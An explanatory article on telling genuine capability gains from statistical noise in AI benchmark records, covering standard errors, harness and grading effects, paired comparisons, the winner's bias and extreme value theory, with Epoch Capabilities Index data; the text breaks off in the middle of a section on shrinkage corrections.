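# Telling real capability jumps from noise in AI benchmark records

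## What a benchmark record is and what can produce one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be mathematics problems, programming jobs or small games, and the score is often the share of tasks a model gets right. A record is a score higher than every earlier score on the same measure, and developers usually announce it as a state-of-the-art result. Records get much attention, partly because forecasters fit trends to them to judge how fast AI is improving.

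By itself, a benchmark record shows only that one score is higher than all earlier ones. The model may be more capable than its predecessors, but the score may also reflect a lucky measurement, the best of many tries, or easier test conditions. The statistics of records and extreme values, which developed around questions such as how high the worst flood in a century will be, can distinguish some of these explanations but not others.

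### The frontier curve

A frontier curve plots the best score so far against time. It is a running maximum, so its height after scores X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ is the largest of them. Because it never falls, a lucky score can raise it but an unlucky one can't lower it. Suppose four models all have a true ability of 50 and score 49, 52, 47 and 53. Their average is 50.25, close to the truth, because the errors mostly cancel. The frontier curve reads 49, 52, 52, 53. It rises four points although ability did not change, and the 47 has no effect on it.

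Trend estimates often rest on such curves. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits its trend line only to models that beat every earlier one. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, likewise counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, and acknowledges that some leads ended because of differences within the margin of error. Tracking only the record-setters is useful because many releases are small or cheap models that nobody meant to be the best, and averaging them in would hide the frontier. But it also lets lucky scores accumulate in the curve.

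### Four causes of a new record

Most readers assume that a new record comes from greater ability. If it does, the new model would still beat the old one in a repeat of the comparison with new tasks and new runs. Noise is the part of a score that would change in such a repeat. It comes from the particular tasks in the benchmark and from chance in the model's answers, and it can be as large as the gap between two leading models.

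More attempts can also produce a record, even if no model is better than before, because the highest of twenty noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of five. An attempt here means any model, variant or run that could have set a record, whether or not anyone published its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a small example. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two set-ups. In the more favourable set-up, the six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%. The headline figure was the highest of the six, 99.9%, which came from the "high" setting, although two settings allowed more effort. Chance could plausibly explain why "high" beat those two, but a single run at each setting is not enough to tell.

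The same tests show how much a change in measurement method can change a score. The two set-ups differed in the harness, the software that presents the games to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

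Much of the public discussion ignored this difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that the widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. That is still too large a gain to dismiss the record as an artefact. But the earlier model was also capable of more than its official score suggested. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining its reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

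A simple equation keeps these causes apart. Write a model's observed score as

X = a + e,

where a is its true ability on the benchmark's scale and e is noise, which averages zero over repeated measurements. When a new model takes the record from an old one, the margin is

X(new) − X(old) = [a(new) − a(old)] + [e(new) − e(old)].

Only the first bracket represents progress. Extra attempts inflate the second bracket, because the highest of many scores usually has a positive e. Changing how scores are measured adds another term, m, which shifts every score under the new conditions.

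The statistical tests differ in which of these terms they are meant to estimate. Repeated runs of one model show the spread of e, because a stays the same. Calculations about the best of many attempts estimate the winner's likely e, so that one can subtract it. The rate at which records fall helps show whether a is rising at all. A test for a jump checks whether one model's a lies above the earlier trend, while a test for acceleration checks whether a has begun to rise faster. Retesting a record holder on new tasks gives a new e that nobody has selected for being high. None of these methods removes m; that requires measuring the old and new models in the same way.

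### A jump in level and an acceleration in slope

A jump is a one-off rise in the level of ability beyond what the earlier trend predicts, while an acceleration is a lasting increase in the trend's slope. People use both words loosely for any surprising result. The made-up frontier curves below all rise by 2 points per period until period 4.

| Frontier curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
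| Old trend continues | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Jump of 4 points in period 5 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 112 | 114 | 116 | 118 |
| Acceleration to 6 points per period | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 |
| Old trend, with a lucky score in period 5 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 114 |

After the jump, the curve stays permanently 4 points above the old trend. With the acceleration, the gap grows from 4 points to 8, 12 and 16. In the last row, ability never left the old trend. The period 5 model scored 112 although its ability was 108, so the curve stayed flat until later models reached 112.

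In period 5, all three surprises are the same number, so a reader who sees only the new record of 112 cannot tell them apart, however carefully it was measured. Later scores separate them within a period or two in this example, but real series take longer because every entry is noisy.

### What the ECI and the time horizon measure

Arguments about recent AI progress lean heavily on two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability that Epoch AI estimates from scores on many benchmarks. Its purpose is to get round a weakness of individual benchmarks, on which weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, stitched around 40 benchmarks together by assuming that each model has one capability number, much as a chess player has an Elo rating. Each benchmark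 in turn has a difficulty and a slope. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score climbs from there. Of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, a rise from ECI 140 to 150 takes the expected score from 25% to 72% on one (ARC-AGI, an ancestor of the games above) and from 39% to 59% on the other (WeirdML). A fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone.

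The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. New data can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it, because the scores are interdependent. The index also inherits flaws in the benchmark results it combines, since developers may selectively report flattering results or tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI adds its own evaluations and results from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting, but these do less to limit the effect of tuning. "True ability" on this scale therefore means ability at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

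The other measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the model on the tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that one of the measure's main authors corrects in a note for METR (2026). The same author thinks many people overstate the measure's precision, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable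 with its task suite.

The two scales are related. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

### Thirteen ECI records

The ECI provides a real series on which to try the statistics, starting with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 list 13 reasoning models that held the ECI record when they were released. A straight line through their scores rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the leading non-reasoning models. Epoch AI found signs of a similar speed-up in three of four capability measures.

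| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | 6.64 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 1.96 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 0.45 |
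| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | none (fixed) | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 2.33 |
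| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 0.77 |

The first gain is measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130.00. GPT-5 has no interval because it is one of the scale's two fixed points. Each interval is the 90% range in which Epoch AI places a model relative to those two points.

Ability clearly rose over the whole period, as the series climbs almost 26 points, several times the width of any interval in it. The individual gains are much less certain. Seven of the twelve intervals include the previous record holder's score, and three of the gains are below one point. Comparing intervals this way is only a rough guide, because models share benchmarks and their errors may be correlated. Overlap between two intervals therefore does not show that the models are equal.

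The latest entry is the most fragile. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Another mid-year version of the index, in Epoch AI's data on how long each model had led, put Fable 5 at 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29, so Fable 5 set no record in that version. By 1 September Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.77 points, although the models had not changed.

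The table, like any frontier curve, leaves out near misses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 154.98, which was 0.09 points below the record at the start of that day. Google DeepMind's May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 143.04, below the March version, and only the March score is on the curve. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06, both within 1.5 points of the top score. Epoch AI's full data include these models, but variants that developers tested and never released are attempts too, and outsiders don't know how many there were.

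Newer models have since passed all thirteen. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. By the time Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, those two models led the index. Such scores can't safely be added to the table because the scale itself appears to have moved. Lee's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 162, against 161.06 in the September data. That suggests a shift of up to about a point, which is more than the margin by which Claude Fable 5 holds its place.

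## How much one benchmark score varies by chance

The choice of tasks and the randomness of a model's answers both add noise to a benchmark score. Whether a lead such as Claude Fable 5's 0.77 points is meaningful depends on how large that noise is. The software around the model and grading mistakes also cause errors, but these tend to shift a score in the same direction every time.

### The choice of tasks

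Researchers who give a model 500 programming problems want to measure its programming ability in general, but another 500 equally suitable problems would have produced a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out a standard way to measure this variation by treating the tasks as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool and applying the usual statistics of a sample average.

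Suppose a model solves a randomly drawn task with probability p, and each task scores 1 or 0. The average score on one task is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The benchmark score is the average over n tasks. If the tasks are independent, the variance of that average is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is the square root:

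SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 science questions, the same score would have a standard error of 2.8 points.

Related tasks make the true error larger than the formula gives. MGSM, for example, contains 2,500 mathematics questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems, and a model that fails a problem in one language often fails it in others. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

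### Randomness between runs

A model can also get a different score on the same tasks, because it chooses its words partly at random. The formula above already includes this source of noise when the model tries each task once. Miller separates the two parts:

variance of score = (variance of task difficulty + average variance within a task)/n.

If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, the variance from differences between tasks is 1/12 and the variance from randomness between runs is 1/6. Averaging several runs of each task shrinks only the variance between runs. In this example, four runs would halve the total variance, and no number of runs could remove more than two thirds of it.

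*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and sampling setting, ten times each. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score. Repeated runs vary less because the tasks stay the same. Error bars based only on repeated runs are therefore too narrow for judging general ability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds this mistake in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

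Scores still vary between runs when the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, is lowered to 0. At that setting a model should always pick the most likely word, yet *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 web-development tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs. Most flips cancel out in the total. If they were independent and equally likely in both directions, the two scores would typically differ by √113/980, or 1.1 points. The remaining randomness comes from rounding and from how servers process requests together, and a small early difference can change an agent's later steps. Lowering the temperature also changes what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0.

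More runs help, but small gains take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

Run-to-run noise differs greatly between models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five leading models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

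For GPT-6.2 Astra, little of the drop is due to chance. It got 97.8% right on a single try. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would get 16 in a row right 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time. If it always failed the same 2.2% of questions, scattered across the families, that would rise to about 0.978⁴ = 91%. The measured figure was 92.4%, so Astra mostly failed the same questions each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's results varied much more from try to try. It got 68.7% right on a single try, but 83.6% at least once in four tries and only 52.6% in all four. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

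Requiring consistency also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistent accuracy. But the uncertainty grows too, from ±1.5 to ±4.3 points for Astra, and the range for second-placed GPT-6.2 Sol (86.9% ± 5.2) still overlaps with Astra's. These error rates are higher than on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

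### Software and computing resources

For agents, the harness can matter more than either source of chance. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The service that runs the model also affects the score, since some services cut answers short or return errors that count as failures. The set-up has less effect on a simple question-and-answer test. Different prompts and temperatures gave OpenAI's gpt-oss average scores from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, but with 198 questions the standard error is about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing anything.

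Computing resources can change a score by about as much as a typical gap between leaders. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on *Terminal-Bench 2.0* between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups, more than chance would plausibly explain. An agent that runs out of time or memory can fail a task it could otherwise have solved. The developers of Terminal-Bench recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The model's thinking budget also affects scores. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its consistent accuracy on Humanity's First Exam from 63.1% to 80.5%.

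Most of these effects are part of m, the shift caused by measurement conditions. Testing both models in one set-up removes only part of this shift, because a harness may suit one model better than another. The set-up also varies within the ECI, because Epoch AI uses a model's highest score across settings on each benchmark. This captures the upper range of the model's performance but also favours scores that are high by chance.

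### Grading errors

Suppose a grader rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones. A model that truly solves a share p of the tasks then scores, on average,

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

If f and g are the same for both models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g. Rerunning the test does not fix this, because the errors in the answer key remain.

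According to Epoch AI, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4, the hardest tier, were faulty in the first version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a true lead of 10 points in Tiers 1–3 would have appeared as 5.7 points. To correct for this, the ECI rescales the old scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For example, a score of 40% out of a possible 57% becomes 70%.

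In June 2026, a new version of FrontierMath corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and dropped another 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that relays Epoch AI's announcement. This would be expected if the errors had lowered all models' scores about equally.

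Grading seems to add much less error in Humanity's First Exam, where an AI model marks the answers. When Kelly and colleagues had a second model check the answers marked wrong, it flagged 3% of them as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all answers. The check did not cover wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A record is a comparison, so the relevant error is that of the difference between two scores. If two models took separate sets of tasks, their variances would add:

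SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

For two models that score near 80% on 500 tasks each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.5 points, so a lead would have to reach about 5 points to be significant at the 95% level.

When both models take the same tasks, some of the error cancels. An unusually hard selection lowers both scores and may leave the gap between them almost unchanged. The paired standard error takes this into account:

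SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)),

where r is the correlation between the models' results on individual tasks. If r is 0.5 and the models have equal standard errors, the error of the difference is the same as that of a single score, 1.8 points here.

When each task is scored right or wrong, the gap between two models depends only on the tasks that exactly one of them solves. If, out of n tasks, the new model alone solves b and the old model alone solves c, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. In each of the made-up cases below, the new model scores 82% and the old one 80% on the same 500 tasks.

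| Correlation between models | Only new model succeeds | Only old model succeeds | Standard error of gap | 95% interval for the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 tasks | 72 tasks | 2.5 points | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| 0.68 | 30 tasks | 20 tasks | 1.4 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 0.91 | 12 tasks | 2 tasks | 0.7 points | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The same two headline scores can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence of progress, depending on how far the models' failures overlap.

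Real models usually overlap enough for pairing to help. Across more than 100,000 pairs, Wang found that the paired standard error is typically close to one model's own standard error, as it would be if r = 0.5. Pairing cannot cancel the randomness between runs, which is independent for each model, but averaging several runs can reduce it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a gap must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. Pairing requires results for each task, so headline scores alone are not enough.

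### Leads that depend on a few tasks

Even a statistically solid lead may be narrower than "state of the art" suggests. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared leading models on ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, speech, video, tabular data and forecasting. Each leaderboard averages several component tests. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on each of eight leaderboards and among 14 models on each of the other two, for a total of 1,702 pairs.

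In each pair of models, the one with the better average had to meet three criteria. Its average lead had to exceed 0.2 times the standard deviation of its leads on the component tests, it had to win on more than 60% of the tests, and it had to stay ahead when any fifth of them was removed. The share of pairs that failed at least one criterion ranged from 39% to 75% across the leaderboards and averaged 54%. The two language-model leaderboards had below-average failure rates: 39% on HELM MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and 44% on LiveBench. On HELM MMLU, the failure rate was highest among the top ten models, where new records occur.

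A lead can fail these criteria and still be real. The model's advantage may be concentrated in a few subjects, and removing the tests that favour it is harsher than drawing new tests at random. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly on a conventional test and 39% failed at least one of Oh's criteria, so at least 14% did both. Oh's results are better evidence about how broad leads are than about how often they would disappear in a retest.

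### The ECI steps and their intervals

Combining many benchmarks averages out some of the noise, but the ECI's intervals are still wide compared with the steps between records. The table compares each of the twelve steps after o1-mini with half the width of the new record holder's 90% interval, calculated from Epoch AI's data.

| New record holder | Step | Half-width of 90% interval | Step ÷ half-width |
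|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.03 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.96 | 2.34 | 0.8 |
| o3 | 2.43 | 1.59 | 1.5 |
| o3-pro | 0.45 | 2.67 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | none (fixed) | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.29 | 1.80 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.01 | 2.10 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.15 | 2.98 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.33 | 2.57 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | 2.97 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.77 | 3.22 | 0.2 |

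Seven of the twelve steps are smaller than the half-width and four are larger. The remaining step can't be compared because GPT-5 has no interval. But from Gemini 2.5 Pro onwards, every record holder with an interval beats the record two steps earlier by more than its own half-width.

Two models whose intervals overlap can differ significantly, even without correlated errors. Two independent intervals of ±3 points overlap until the scores are 6 points apart, but the interval for the difference is only ±√(3² + 3²) = ±4.2 points, so a gap of 5 points would be significant. A test can also be too weak to detect a real gain. With a standard error of 2.5 points, as in the unpaired example above, a true improvement of 2 points would reach significance at the 95% level only about 12% of the time.

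Errors that the two models share make the interval for the difference narrower still. GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.16 points, and their intervals overlap. If their errors were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would be ±3.9 points, so the lead could be chance. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be ±2.8 points and would exclude zero. For Claude Fable 5's 0.77-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, the interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were above 0.97. Epoch AI's table gives a separate interval for each model, which doesn't show how correlated the errors are. But Epoch AI recalculates the index on 500 random resamples of its data, so it could count how often one model beats the other within the same resample.

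## How high the best of many equal attempts will score

A standard error applies to a model that someone picked before seeing its score. A record holder got its place by scoring highest, so its score tends to be too high. The excess depends mainly on the noise in each score and the number of attempts.

### From one attempt to the best of many

Suppose that m attempts have the same true ability and independent noise, where m now stands for a number of attempts and no longer for the shift caused by measurement conditions. Let F(x) be the probability that a single attempt scores x or less. The best score is x or less only if all m attempts score x or less. Independent probabilities multiply, so

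P(best score ≤ x) = F(x)^m.

When many equal attempts are made, a score that is very unlikely in any one attempt becomes fairly likely in at least one of them. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) illustrate this in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. No classifier can predict a fair coin, so the true accuracy of each is 50%. The chance that a given classifier calls at least 18 of 20 flips correctly is 0.0002. If 1,000 independent classifiers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 18%. Anyone who saw only that classifier's result would estimate its accuracy at 90% or more.

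The expected maximum is the average value of the best score. To calculate it, one weights each possible best score by its probability density, which is the derivative of F(x)^m:

expected maximum = ∫ x × m × F(x)^(m−1) × f(x) dx,

where f is the density of a single score. The table gives the result for normal noise. The last column applies it to models that truly solve 80% of tasks and take a 500-task benchmark, where the standard error is 1.8 points.

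| Attempts | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | √(2 ln m) | Standard deviation of the best score | Excess over the true 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.59 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.43 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.35 | 5.8 points |

The best of 10 equal models will therefore score about 82.8% on average, and the best of 100 about 84.5%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. The best score also varies less than a single score does, so it reliably exceeds 80%. The best of 10 falls below 80% only if all 10 models do, which happens about once in 1,000 times.

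The third column is a common approximation. The chance that a normal score lies more than x standard deviations above its mean shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2). The best of m attempts should be near the level that only one attempt in m exceeds, so m × exp(−x²/2) = 1, which gives x = √(2 ln m). This formula shows why the excess grows so slowly as m increases. But it ignores a factor that makes the tail thinner, so it is 40% too high for 10 attempts and 15% too high for 1,000.

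### Errors that the attempts share

These figures assume independent noise, as if each model took its own 500 tasks. Usually all models take the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. Let r again be the correlation, now between the errors of any two attempts, and σ the standard error of each. One can then split each error into a part common to all attempts, with variance rσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)σ². The common part averages zero and has no influence on which attempt wins. Only the separate parts inflate the best score:

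average excess = √(1 − r) × σ × expected maximum for m attempts.

With r = 0.5, the best of 10 equal models beats their true score by 1.9 points instead of 2.8, and the best of 100 beats it by 3.2 points instead of 4.5. With r = 0.9, these margins fall to 0.9 and 1.4 points.

Simulations by Møllersen and Holsbø agree with this formula. They simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tested each on 3,000 cases. When the classifiers' errors were independent, the best score averaged 91.7%. They then set the correlation between classifiers to 0.36, a value derived from how often leading models agree on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. The average best score fell to 91.4%, but its standard deviation almost doubled, from 0.18 to 0.35 points, because the classifiers' scores now tended to rise and fall together. When true accuracies also varied over a range of 2.5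 points, with the highest still at 90%, the best score averaged 91.0%. It was lower because weaker classifiers seldom get the top score, so they add little to the effective number of attempts.

Selecting the best of many scores can also hide progress. In the simulation with independent errors, a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would be better than all 1,000 others, but it would have only a 10% chance of reaching 91.7%, the score that the best of them would get on average.

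A few equal attempts can be enough to produce a close record by chance. Claude Fable 5's ECI interval has a half-width of 3.22 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.0 if the errors are normal. With that much noise, the higher-scoring of two equally capable models would score above their true ability by 1.1 points on average, or by 0.8 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Fable 5's lead was 0.77 points.

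### The extreme value theorem

The noise may not be normal, and the best score from many attempts depends on the upper tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest. The extreme value theorem describes this tail without assuming normal noise. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the three types of limit distribution in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a full proof in 1943.

Take the best of m independent scores from one distribution, subtract a centring value and divide by a scale, both of which may depend on m. As m grows, the distribution of the result may settle into a fixed shape that is spread over more than one point. If it does, the theorem says that, apart from a change of centre and scale, the shape must be one of these three:

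| Limit type | Probability that the rescaled maximum is z or less | Upper tail of a single score |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−z)) | Thin, as in the normal distribution |
| Fréchet | exp(−z^(−α)) for z > 0 | Heavy: falls like a power of the score |
| Weibull | exp(−(−z)^α) for z < 0 | Ends at a definite limit |

Here α is a positive number that depends on the tail. The formula exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)) covers all three distributions. The shape parameter ξ is positive for Fréchet and negative for Weibull, and the formula approaches Gumbel as ξ goes to zero.

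A percentage score can't exceed 100%, which rules out Fréchet. Far below that ceiling, Gumbel is a better choice than Weibull, even though Weibull has an upper limit, because the noise there is almost normal. A model that truly solves 80% of tasks has less than one chance in 10⁴⁸ of a perfect score on 500 tasks, so the ceiling has no practical effect on the best of 1,000 attempts.

The normal approximation fails near the ceiling. For models with a true score of 99% on the same benchmark, it gives an average of 100.1% for the best of 100. Calculating F(x)^m directly from the number of tasks solved avoids this error. Each model has a 0.7% chance of a perfect score, so the best of 100 is perfect 48% of the time and averages 99.9%. A ceiling also rules out a Fréchet tail, but that argument doesn't apply to scales with no ceiling, such as the ECI.

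A few records are almost useless for estimating ξ. When statisticians fit the tail to the k scores above a high threshold, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. With 13 scores and a true ξ of zero, a 95% interval would run from about −0.54 to 0.54. A ξ of −0.54 would mean that scores have an upper limit, while 0.54 would mean a tail so heavy that the variance is infinite. The 13 ECI records are even less suitable because they came from models of rising ability, not from repeated draws from one distribution.

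### Limits on the winner's bias

The winner's bias is the average amount by which the best observed score overstates the true ability of the model that got it. For equal attempts, it is the excess calculated above. Whatever the shape of the noise, the bias is at most c√V, where V is the sum of the attempts' noise variances and c depends on how the errors are related. Mathematicians already knew the smallest valid c for arbitrary dependence and for independent errors with identical distributions. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved it for two cases in between.

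| Relation between the errors | Constant c | Limit for 10 models on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any | √((m − 1)/m) | 5.4 points |
| No negative correlations | (m − 1)/m | 5.1 points |
| Independent | √((m − 1)/(2m)) | 3.8 points |
| Independent, identical distributions | (m − 1)/√(m(2m − 1)) | 3.7 points |
| Independent and normal (actual value) | – | 2.8 points |

Each limit covers the worst case in its class. The limit is higher for errors without negative correlations than for independent ones, even though shared errors reduce the bias, because the second row includes contrived errors that are uncorrelated but still depend on one another. The limits are most useful for small numbers of attempts. For 100 independent attempts, the limit is 12.6 points, while normal noise gives 4.5.

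Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the bias on real tests. They ran one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in eight settings that differed in temperature, in the number of worked examples in the prompt and in whether the model reasoned step by step. They then drew random samples from 4,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and treated accuracy on all 4,000 as each setting's true accuracy. When all eight settings answered the same 64 questions, the highest score averaged 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best setting. It averaged 3.5 points above the true accuracy of the setting that earned it, because that setting was not always the best one.

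Splitting the 64 questions instead, so that each setting had its own eight, raised these figures to 18.9 and 21.4 points. Each score then used fewer questions, and luck with the questions no longer cancelled out between settings. Across all the comparisons, separate questions typically inflated the reported best score about five times as much as shared ones did, for the same total number of questions.

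A normal distribution approximated the noise well on larger tests. With 16 questions, the top score's typical excess over the best candidate's true accuracy was 60% of what a normal model with the same correlations predicted, rising to 96% with 1,024 questions.

### Correcting a winning score

The simplest correction is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average. Suppose that true abilities are normally distributed around an average μ with variance τ², and that the noise is normal with variance σ². The best estimate of the true ability of a model that scored X is then

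μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (X − μ).

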